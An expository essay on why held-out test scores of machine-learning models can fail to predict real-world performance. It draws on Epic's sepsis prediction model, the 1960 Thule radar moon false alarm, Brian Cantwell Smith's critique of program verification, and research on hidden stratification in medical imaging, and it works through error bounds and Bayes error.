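# Out-of-distribution failure and the limits of testing learned models in their training representation

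## What a test on held-out data measures

Out-of-distribution failure occurs when a machine-learning model performs well on data like its training data but badly on data of another kind. Researchers have found it in models that recognise images, answer questions and predict illness from hospital charts. Part of the cause lies in the records a model receives, such as pixels, chart entries or answers on a form. Its developers decide in advance which measurements, categories and labels these records contain. This fixed scheme, the training representation, is usually used in testing as well as training.

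In a held-out test, the usual kind, developers set aside part of a dataset, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says machine learning depends on this "one simple trick". *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language and vision. It found that they relied heavily on test data from the same distribution as the training data and typically reported results without error bars.

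### From a patient to a score

Epic Systems, an American hospital software vendor, supplies a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

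Let w stand for a real case, such as a woman in a hospital bed, with everything that is true of her, including the bacteria in her blood, the colour of her skin and the paracetamol she took before she left home. The hospital turns w into a record x = φ(w), where φ is the whole recording process. This process includes the instruments, whether a nurse takes her temperature at two in the morning or at six, whether anyone draws blood, and which fields the software provides. The model receives only x, so it has no access to anything φ leaves out.

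The model is a function f that computes a score between 0 and 100 from the current x every 15 minutes. Each hospital picks a threshold, and staff receive an alert when the score is above it.

To grade the scores, Wong and colleagues labeled each encounter from the chart, using a published rule called Sepsis-3. The recorded label, y, is 1 if staff ordered a body-fluid culture and gave antibiotics within a set window, and the patient's organ function worsened by at least two points on a standard scale around the same time. The outcome of interest, y*, is whether the patient really has sepsis, which doctors want to know while treatment can still help. A septic patient whom nobody cultures or treats has y* = 1 but y = 0, and Wong and colleagues list this gap among the limitations of their study.

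### Risk and the error bound

Training adjusts the parameters of f until its outputs agree with y on the training records, so agreement on those records is little evidence that f will be accurate on new ones. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave every training image a random label. The network fitted all of the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A held-out test avoids this problem because its records were not used in training.

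What the test estimates is the expected error, or risk. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers this is

R = P(f(x) ≠ y),

the probability that the model and the recorded label disagree on a fresh record from the distribution p(x, y). The test itself yields the measured error R̂, the share of n held-out records on which they disagree. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, insists on keeping the two apart, since an accuracy figure is an average over a sample and carries no statement of its own uncertainty.

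Hoeffding's inequality supplies that statement. Hold f fixed. Each test record then contributes an error of 0 or 1, these contributions are independent, and each has mean R. For any such set of n numbers,

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of being misled that one is willing to accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂ − R| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

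For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model errs on 8% of 10,000 held-out records, its risk is between 6.6% and 9.4%, at 95% confidence.

The held-out bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and it assumes nothing about how training works or the shape of the data. A standard bound based on training error instead grows with √(p/m), for p parameters and m training examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that such a bound gives no useful guarantee once parameters outnumber examples, as they do in most modern networks. The held-out bound is, if anything, too cautious. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Hoeffding's inequality is extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. For a model with a true error of 1%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of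 0.2 percentage points rather than 1.4.

A model can have a low error rate and still miss every case of a rare outcome. About 3.3% of the encounters in the four-site sepsis study met the sepsis criteria, so a rule that never raised an alert would be wrong in only 3.3% of them. Ten thousand such encounters include about 330 septic patients, so an estimate of the share of septic patients a model misses has an n of 330, and its margin widens to about 7.5 points. Clinical studies therefore tend to report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC averages over pairs of patients, so its margin needs a different formula, but the conditions below still apply.

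### What the bound takes for granted

Among other conditions, the bound requires that the test records be independent and that the model be fixed before the test begins. Medical records are often not independent. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients, so some patients appeared more than once. The second version produced a median of 93 scores per patient at the University of Michigan, and counting each score as a separate test record would make n far too large. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model on the same held-out records and keeps the best has used those records to choose f, so the bound no longer applies to the chosen version.

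A careful developer can meet those conditions, but three others depend on the world: the same recording process, the same population and a label that users can trust. The distribution p(x, y) arises from a population of real cases, from φ, and from the procedure that assigns y. If any of these changes, the distribution and its risk may change too, while the bound still describes the old risk. Ten million held-out records from the old distribution would shrink the margin to 0.04 points, but they would not correct for the change.

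The population condition can fail without being noticed. When no blood count is available in the first hour, scores from the second version vary so much that Epic recommends discarding them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count, so the published AUROC does not cover them. This exclusion removed 30.1% of the encounters with sepsis at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

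Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and data from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, set out the standard ways in which the two can differ:

- Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of records. A hospital opens a geriatric ward and the charts of eighty-year-olds become common, though any given chart carries the same risk as before.
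- Label shift is a change in p(y), the distribution of labels. Sepsis made up 2.2% of encounters at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given record. A hospital begins to order cultures on slighter suspicion, so more patients with the same early chart end up with the label "sepsis".

In practice the three occur together in unknown proportions, as Gardner and colleagues stress. On one of their 15 tasks, predicting sepsis within six hours, the accuracy of a well-tuned decision-tree model fell by about 6 percentage points between groups of patients with different lengths of stay. They chose tasks that showed a gap, so this is not an estimate of the typical loss.

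### The question a held-out score settles

A held-out score estimates, within a known margin, how often a model will disagree with the recorded label on new records that the same process makes from the same population. Often that is what people want to know. Hutchinson and colleagues separate evaluations of a learning method from evaluations of an application, and someone who wants to know which of two methods learns more from a dataset needs little beyond a held-out comparison. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) grant held-out testing this much, but deny that it guarantees anything about behaviour in deployment.

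The developer's figure for the second Epic model held up. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at their four. Each of the four had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, which probably made the new records more like the training records. Even so, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

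Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. External validation at Michigan, which tested the finished model on cases from another place, found 0.63, and at the hospital's alert threshold the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three external studies and found a similar AUROC of 0.65. The label had also changed, so the move to new hospitals may not explain the whole drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

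*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a test result can depend on which predictions are counted. The study kept the model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis constant and varied only which predictions it included. The first version of the model had an AUROC of 0.87 with every score up to discharge, and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When the study also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Early charts contain less data, which may explain some of the fall. Still, a doctor who wants a warning before she suspects sepsis herself needs the last figure, which she could not infer from the first.

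### Where the failures come from

A model can fail because the record x is unlike those in its training data. For example, if a laboratory switches to different units, x may fall in a region where the training data had few or no examples. The record is then out-of-distribution, whether or not the patient is unusual. An ordinary held-out test contains few such records, but anyone with access to the training data can check for this problem by comparing x with that data.

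A model can also fail on a familiar record if the recorded label differs from the outcome of interest, so that y ≠ y*. Held-out testing cannot expose this, because it counts agreement with y as success. The two can differ in timing alone. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed vignettes of real sepsis cases and would have started antibiotics, on average, 7.0 hours before the onset time that Sepsis-3 assigns. An alert two hours before that onset counts as early in the test, but by those clinicians' judgement it would come about five hours late.

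The remaining source is indistinguishable cases, which are real cases w₁ and w₂ that differ in a way that matters but have φ(w₁) = φ(w₂). Suppose two patients have the same normal temperature on the chart, one because she is well and the other because of paracetamol that nobody recorded. Since f receives the same x for both, it must return the same score, and neither a larger model nor longer training on the same fields can change that. A held-out test counts the resulting errors at the rate they occur in the test data. It does not reveal their cause, and the rate can differ where the unrecorded factor, here paracetamol, is more or less common.

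The term "out-of-distribution" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether the record or the real case is unusual. A traveller might arrive with an infection that no patient in the training hospitals ever had. She has a fever, a fast pulse and a raised white-cell count, like hundreds of pneumonia patients in the training data, so her record is ordinary even though the real case is new. If she differs from those patients only in what φ left out, no comparison of her chart with the training charts can show that her case is new.

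## Why agreement with the data is not agreement with the world

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, detected its own pulses reflected from the rising moon. The radar was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the US Air Force was building to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its designers had not planned for the moon's echoes, which looked ordinary in the radar's record, and NORAD, the North American air defence command, received an alarm at the highest level then in use. The radar had entered service only days earlier, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study.

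A radar works out an object's distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. At the edge of the Thule radar's planned range, 2,500 nautical miles, that delay is about 0.03 seconds. Echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds. The radar had sent many more pulses by then, so a late echo could look like a prompt echo of a recent pulse. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the echoes looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles, so a single echo was not enough to tell the moon from a missile.

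Accounts differ on how the alarm ended. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) says common sense prevailed because international tensions were low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. Ray, and Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, give the more technical reason that NORAD treated the alarm as false because the computers predicted no points of impact. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some accounts describe a calm check of the system and others something close to panic. Human intuition plays a smaller part in the official histories than in Smith's account, since the officers had a second output from the same system to guide them.

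### Smith's argument

Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that proving the warning software correct would not have prevented the alarm. He was criticizing program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to supply such proofs.

Smith starts from how people build software. Before writing a program to administer a drug, a designer decides what to take into account. That might include the patient's weight and how fast the body absorbs the drug, but not her taste in music. Smith calls the result a model, or at one point a conceptual model, which is clearer now that "model" often means something trained on data. The conceptual model behind an automatic traffic light includes the metal in cars, which sensors under the road detect. Bicycles often contain too little iron to change the light. Smith also once saw the cross-traffic get a green light when a tractor was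 only halfway across the junction.

The program is thus linked to the world through the conceptual model. Logicians have a well-developed theory of how programs and other descriptions correspond to a conceptual model, but Smith says there is no theory of how the conceptual model corresponds to the world, and little agreement on what one would look like.

A correctness proof requires a specification, which states what the program should achieve. The proof shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Smith's example is a program that factors numbers. The specification requires it to take C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification did not exclude 1. Even after the programmer excludes 1, a new version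 might return −1 and −14.

Smith concludes that the proof establishes only that two formal descriptions are compatible. He thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness". People write the program and the specification in terms of the same conceptual model, so the two can agree perfectly and share its omissions. For example, the Air Force's requirement of November 1957, as Ray summarises it, called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Software could have fully met that requirement and still raised a false alarm when it detected the moon.

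Designers can't close every gap in a specification by being more careful, because people normally cover such gaps with common sense, which they can't write out in full. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier by specification alone. It must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet that specification, and so might a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer could also put a running toaster inside a working refrigerator and complain that the refrigerator breaks the temperature rule.

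Smith accepts that we have to leave things out, since nobody could think or compute otherwise. But an action based on a partial description still affects the whole situation. A program may calculate a dose from weight and age alone, but the drug acts on the whole patient, including everything the designer ignored.

For the same reason, Smith puts limited trust in simulation. Engineers build a simulation from a conceptual model, so running it tests the program against that model and not against the world. He observes that people are usually persuaded to rely on a program after it has worked reliably for a long time in its intended setting. The American missile-defence system then under discussion, estimated at ten million lines of code, could not have had such a trial without a nuclear war.

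He ended the talk by predicting that "there will always be another moon-rise". By then, other things had already caused false alarms at Thule. Ray reports that after engineers filtered out the moon, false alarms came from maintenance equipment and from vehicles driving near the radar reflectors. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms until a modification in July 1961 stopped those alarms.

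### From specifications to test sets

Machine-learning developers seldom write the kind of specification Smith had in mind. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) borrow David Schlangen's distinction between defining a task by describing it and defining it by giving a dataset of inputs paired with the right outputs. They find that machine-learning researchers tend to let the dataset define the task. The test set then serves as the specification, the trained model f as the program, and the training representation as the conceptual model.

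When f(x) = y on a test record, the model's output agrees only with the recorded label, which is part of the same representation. Such agreement can be unhelpful. For example, a sepsis score that rises only after doctors have ordered antibiotics can match the label, but by then the doctors already suspect an infection.

A short inequality makes the gap exact. If the model agrees with the recorded label, and the label agrees with the outcome of interest, then the model is right about the outcome. It can be wrong only where at least one of those agreements fails, so

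P(f(x) ≠ y*) ≤ P(f(x) ≠ y) + P(y ≠ y*).

By similar reasoning, the error rate on the left is at least the difference between the two probabilities on the right. If a model disagrees with the labels on 5% of records, and 10% of the labels are wrong, its error rate on the outcome users care about could be anything from 5% to 15%. A held-out test measures only the 5%, however many records it contains.

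Test data differ from specifications in one important way, though. A designer can write a specification without observing anything, so the designer's mistaken beliefs about the world can end up in it unchecked. A test record normally starts with a measurement of a real case, so it can contradict what the developers believed. If they assumed that septic patients always run a fever, the charts of septic patients with normal temperatures would be evidence against a model built on that assumption.

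If the engineers at Thule had recorded a month of echoes before connecting the alarm, and had labeled all of them "no attack", the recordings would very probably have included a moonrise. A test on them would then have exposed the fault even if no one had thought of the moon. Smith's argument therefore applies less strictly to a held-out test than to a proof or a simulation.

But the same recordings could not have included satellites launched later. They would also have contained no Soviet missiles, so the engineers could have estimated the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed attacks. To estimate the second rate, they would have needed to simulate attacks, which requires a conceptual model of what an attack looks like.

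Data also contain only what the recording process keeps of the world. In November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack that existed only in test software. Smith repeats the usual story that an operator mounted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects this, reporting that the simulation reached the live display by a route that NORAD could never reproduce. Studying the display more carefully would not necessarily have shown whether the attack was real. According to a later account by Robert Gates, then on the National Security Council staff, the president's adviser learned that the warning was false when he heard that other warning systems had reported no launches.

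### Replies to Smith

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin rejects Smith's claim that every program rests on a conceptual model. He takes "model" to mean a separate object that shares some properties of the original, such as a scale aircraft in a wind tunnel. A program that finds greatest common divisors needs no such model, because its subject is mathematics itself, and a mathematician can prove that it does what its users require. Ladkin adds that on some realist views the number five is present in a bowl of five oranges, so reasoning about the number is reasoning about the bowl. Smith had already granted that mathematics is a special case. Ladkin accepts that nobody can establish precisely whether a drug dispenser or a missile-warning system matches its users' intentions, and those are closer to the systems that people now train on data.

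Ladkin also uses an argument of George Berkeley's against Smith. Berkeley objected that if people perceived only ideas of things, as a theory often attributed to John Locke holds, they could never find out whether the ideas resembled the things. Likewise, Ladkin argues, designers who can judge how well a conceptual model fits the world must have some access to the world apart from the model, so they can sometimes describe the world directly.

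This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the gap between conceptual model and world can't be crossed, but Smith thinks people regularly cross it by acting and noticing what goes wrong. The reply also gives little reassurance about testing, because a held-out test contains only charts, while a doctor can compare a chart with the patient.

Ladkin's third complaint is about Smith's claim that every act of categorisation does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. Ladkin answers that if his jacket is red, it is red whether or not he also mentions its size or its pockets. He seems to be right, and Smith's wording was too strong. But a chart can be accurate in every entry and still leave out what distinguishes one patient from another, and the argument about testing depends only on this weaker point.

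In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that verification was impossible in principle, because programs run on physical machines and our knowledge of those machines is empirical and uncertain. A year later, the logician Jon Barwise surveyed the resulting dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* and found Fetzer too pessimistic. He argued that all applied mathematics relies on a fit between a mathematical model and the thing it describes. Usually nobody can prove the fit, but successful predictions can justify trusting it, and engineers' mathematical models of computers are better than most.

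Fetzer describes a gap between a program and the machine that runs it. Smith's gap is between the conceptual model and the machine's surroundings, so a flawless computer at Thule would still have reported the moon as a missile attack. Barwise cites Smith and largely agrees with him. He separates program correctness from computer system correctness, which also requires that the machine carry out the intended task in the real world. Many of the bugs in released software, he says, are failures to anticipate where and how people would use it, rather than programming errors. He calls it the "Fallacy of Identification" when someone confuses a mathematical model with the thing it stands for.

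Barwise's more relaxed attitude also suits machine learning better than a demand for proof. He holds that a good mathematical model has to match its subject in normal circumstances. A held-out score is real evidence of that match, but it doesn't provide a way to tell when circumstances have stopped being normal.

In *The Role of Models in Computer Science*, Fetzer (1999) starts from Smith's paper. He treats specifications as models of problems, programs as models of possible solutions, and programming languages as models of machines. This adds more relations to Smith's account, but it does not ensure that the model matches the world.

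Some specialists in software safety think most of the danger comes from this last link. The computing blogger egdaylight quotes Nancy Leveson's judgement that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", and connects it with Smith. Leveson's claim is sweeping, but it concerns what has gone wrong in practice, which Smith could not establish by arguing from principle.

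### Registration and the museum of everything

In his 1985 talk, Smith describes a designer who keeps some features of the world and ignores others, as if the features were already there to be chosen. He later decided that this skipped the harder step of finding the world intelligible as objects and properties at all, which he called "registration" in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). Melanie Mitchell's tribute, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), quotes his view that objects and properties result from practices of registration and are not the world's "pregiven structure".

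A sepsis dataset contains encounters, suspected infections and onset times. Somebody had to decide when one encounter ends and the next begins, and how far a patient's organs must deteriorate before sepsis has started. Those decisions are fixed before a model is trained on the dataset. Developers could in principle restore missing properties one by one if the recording process φ only dropped them from a fixed list, but there may be no complete list to restore if people also have to decide what belongs on it.

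One can accept the practical point without accepting the metaphysics. A doctor who believes that sepsis is a definite condition, regardless of its name, can still agree that Sepsis-3 is only one rule for recording it. Mitchell extends the idea to language models, which she says receive the world "on a silver platter" in human-written text. Experiments on these models' internal states are needed to determine whether those states nevertheless correspond to things in the world.

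Mitchell also endorses a much larger claim from Smith's 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, that neither deep learning nor any other approach yet proposed would lead to genuine intelligence. Smith held that such systems excel at calculation, which he called reckoning, but lack judgment, by which he meant deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. The 1985 argument does not depend on this claim. It concerns what agreement between two descriptions can establish, and Smith applied it to people as well. A person with only seconds to decide on a nuclear launch worried him for much the same reasons as a computer would. Even if a machine had excellent judgment, scoring it only on hospital charts would leave the same questions open. Progress in AI since 2019 bears far more on Smith's claim about intelligence than on the 1985 argument.

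A paper by Raji and colleagues opens with a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After passing through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Mitchell compares the museum to an AI system's training data. She says that however much data the system is trained on, some things remain outside it, and that AI can't yet deal with them reliably. The comparison doesn't establish her claim about reliability, because a finite test doesn't measure performance on everything else, and that performance might be good.

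Raji and colleagues use the story more narrowly, to criticise benchmarks (shared datasets with a scoring rule) that researchers treat as measures of a general ability such as "visual understanding". They question the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is taken to measure. ImageNet's creators hoped their collection of labelled photographs would "map the entire world of objects", but they took its categories from WordNet, an English-language database of words built for another purpose. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images whose country of origin researchers could identify came from the United States, against about 1% each from China and India. Searching for images in Hindi instead of English would have produced quite different pictures of a wedding or of spice.

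General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a set of language tasks, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its creators cut these to eight or nine, partly for reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. In 2021 Microsoft nonetheless described beating the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

As Raji and colleagues say, the scores are still useful, since a benchmark can rank methods on the task it contains. But whether a score is good enough depends on its use. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for a botanist sorting irises but not for someone about to eat a mushroom. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated setting and study broader abilities in other ways, such as audits, analysis of individual errors and test items that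 each probe one skill. They don't think a larger general benchmark would solve the problem.

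## What is lost when a real case is turned into data

People who build a dataset can lose parts of the real world in four ways. They may not measure a property that matters, such as a drug a patient took at home. They may put different things into one category, or have no category for something that turns up. They may also leave some cases out of the dataset entirely. The first three losses can show up as errors in a held-out test, though the errors rarely point to the cause. The omitted cases have no effect on the test score.

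### A property nobody measured

If 1,000 patients have identical values in every field that a sepsis model receives, the model has to give them all the same answer. If 300 of them have sepsis, "no" is wrong for 300 patients and "yes" is wrong for 700, so the model's lowest possible error rate for this group is 30%.

Suppose 400 of these patients had taken paracetamol, which lowers a fever, and that 260 of them have sepsis, compared with 40 of the other 600. If the chart had a field for paracetamol, a model could answer "yes" for the 400 and "no" for the rest. It would be wrong for 140 + 40 = 180 of the 1,000 patients, or 18%.

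A held-out test on the original charts can't show that 120 of the 300 errors were avoidable. Some patients in the test data have the same record and different labels, but careless labelling or chance would produce the same pattern. A developer could easily conclude that these patients are just hard to diagnose.

The same reasoning limits every model. For a given record x, let p = P(y=1|x), the share of cases with that record whose label is 1. Answering 1 is wrong with probability 1 − p and answering 0 is wrong with probability p, so the best available answer is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Averaging over all records gives

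R(f) ≥ E[min(p, 1 − p)].

Statisticians call the right-hand side the Bayes error. No classifier that receives only x can have a lower error rate. The formula also holds if we replace the recorded label y with the outcome of interest y*, though the Bayes error may then be different.

More data of the same kind does not lower the floor. It helps a developer estimate p for each record, which can bring a model closer to the floor. But among a million charts like the ones above, 30% of the patients would still have sepsis. Adding a new field to the record can lower the floor, because patients whose records were identical may then have different ones.

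A second limit concerns information. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A yes-or-no outcome has an uncertainty of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Among the 1,000 patients, the uncertainty about sepsis is 0.88 bits without the paracetamol field and 0.59 bits with it, so the field is worth about 0.3 bits. For any recording process φ,

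I(Y; φ(W)) ≤ I(Y; W).

This is called the data processing inequality. It holds because anyone with the whole case W could apply φ to it and work out whatever follows from the record. The inequality also applies to every later step that uses only the record, including the model's computation. If a developer fills in a missing temperature with an estimate based on the patient's other readings, the chart looks more complete but contains no more information about her.

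The two limits don't always change together. Suppose instead that 160 of the 400 patients who took paracetamol have sepsis, as do 140 of the other 600. The field now separates patients with a 40% risk from patients with a 23% risk, a difference a doctor might want to know about. But "no" is still more likely to be correct for both groups, so the lowest possible error rate stays at 30%.

### How close a model comes to the floor

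A richer record can't raise the lowest error a model could achieve, but a model trained on it may still do worse. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) imaged slices of prostate tissue at ten infrared wavelengths, whose absorption depends on the tissue's chemistry. They then stained the same slices with the dye that pathologists normally use and imaged them in ordinary colour. A neural network could reliably turn the infrared images into stained ones. Turning stained images into infrared ones often failed where the stained tissue looked ambiguous, which suggests that the stained images lacked some of the chemical information.

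Yet networks trained to find tumours in the stained images were right 83.9% of the time on new patients, while those trained on the infrared images were right only 76.4% of the time. When Oh and colleagues converted the infrared images into imitation stained ones and trained on those, accuracy was 83.2%. The conversion could not have added information about any particular piece of tissue, so the infrared images must already have contained enough to reach about 83%, and the networks trained directly on them had not learned to use it. When the team reduced each infrared image to a single average spectrum and retrained, accuracy on new patients fell by less than half a percentage point, so the infrared networks had gained little from spatial detail.

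A poor held-out score can mean that the records lack information needed for the prediction or that the model uses the records poorly, and you can't tell which from the score alone. One way to find out is to estimate the floor, the lowest error rate any model could achieve from those records. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, do this for two-class problems without training a model. If someone supplies the probability p that each record belongs to the positive class, the average of min(p, 1 − p) estimates the floor. With 10,000 records, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

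The hard part is getting p. Ishida and colleagues suggest asking many people to label each record and using the share who answer "yes". In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) found that this can go wrong on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object. Its creators had searched the internet for pictures of each kind, shrunk them to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the ones with wrong labels. Other researchers later had about 50 people label each of the shrunken test images. The floor estimated from those labels was higher than the actual error rate of a good image-recognition model, which would be impossible if the estimate were right.

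Ushio and colleagues explain that the original labels came, in effect, from the full-size pictures, while the later labellers had only the small ones. The model also had only the small ones, yet it matched the original labels. The labellers' disagreement therefore reflected how much people could make out in a tiny image, which contained more information than they could see. Similarly, when a panel of doctors disagree about a chart, their disagreement is weak evidence that the chart lacks the answer.

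### Different things under one label

A dataset can also lose a distinction because its categories are too broad, though the records may still contain the difference. Two x-rays with the same label can look quite different, and a model could learn to handle both, but the dataset has no field that would let a tester score them separately.

Suppose a disease has a common form, which makes up 95% of cases, and a rare form, which makes up the other 5%. A model recognises 98% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy on the disease is

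0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.931 + 0.010 = 0.941.

A tester who has only the single label "disease" sees that the model detects 94.1% of patients with the disease, which sounds fine. In a test with 2,000 such patients, the model would miss 118, including 80 of the 100 with the rare form. All 80 errors count towards the score, but the labels don't show that these patients have the same form of the disease.

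Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues looked for this problem in three sets of x-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). "Hidden stratification" is their name for when a category contains groups of cases that the dataset doesn't identify. The most worrying example came from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax. In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain.

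A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on CXR14 and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The team then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The published score therefore mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. Patients without a drain are the ones a warning could help, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

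The team also found gaps in the other two sets of x-rays. A model for hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Missing one more subtle fracture would lower the second figure by 2.6 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In the third set, the label "abnormal" covered both metal implants and worn joints, and the AUROC was 0.98 for implants but 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap would harm patients, because worn joints are rarely urgent or unexpected.

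They compare three ways of finding such groups. A specialist can relabel the test set in more detail, but only with distinctions somebody has thought of. A specialist can also read through the errors, as with the chest drains, but may not spot a rare pattern. Third, an algorithm can sort the cases. When the team grouped the pneumothorax images by the model's internal states, only 17% of the images in a group with many errors showed drains, against 84% in a group with few. The same method found almost no difference between its groups in the dataset of abnormal bones and joints.

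Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) developed the third approach further in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They sorted images into 15 groups using the model's predictions and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. In a test set of 68,496 images of skin lesions, they found a group of 738 on which a cancer classifier was right only 5% of the time. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, since 721 of the 738 lesions were benign. The group made up about 1% of the test set, so these errors lowered the overall accuracy by only about one point.

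The 2025 paper also covered 223,228 chest x-rays. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) analysed them in more detail, using a model that detects enlarged hearts. When Bissoto's team grouped the test images by recorded properties such as age, sex, race and the direction of the x-ray beam, the model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. Across the 15 groups that the algorithm found, it ranged from 61% to 92%. The model detected between 39% and 60% of enlarged hearts in the recorded groups, and between 10% and 98% in the algorithm's groups.

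Part of this wider range comes from the method. The algorithm uses the model's predictions to form the groups, so it can group images for which the model nearly always makes a positive prediction. Such a group will have few missed cases and many false alarms almost by definition, and the group with 61% accuracy was of this kind. Other groups are harder to attribute to the method. Two of them contained many patients with tubes and other medical devices and had similar recorded properties, yet the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues could not identify what distinguished the two groups. Their dataset is unusually well documented, so a hospital with fewer recorded properties would probably find more groups it couldn't explain.

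The team also tested the method on x-rays after adding two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. The algorithm separated all four combinations without any information about the marks. This is good evidence that it can find a strong effect, but real differences between patients may be much fainter than a tag in the corner of an image.

Developers can test a group separately only if they can identify its members. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for evaluating each relevant group separately, and notes that this requires identifying data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the properties developers have recorded. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a model for breast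 x-rays was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, an irregular pattern in the tissue, even after the study adjusted for age, race and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly linked to misses, so a test that compared only those groups would not have found the problem.

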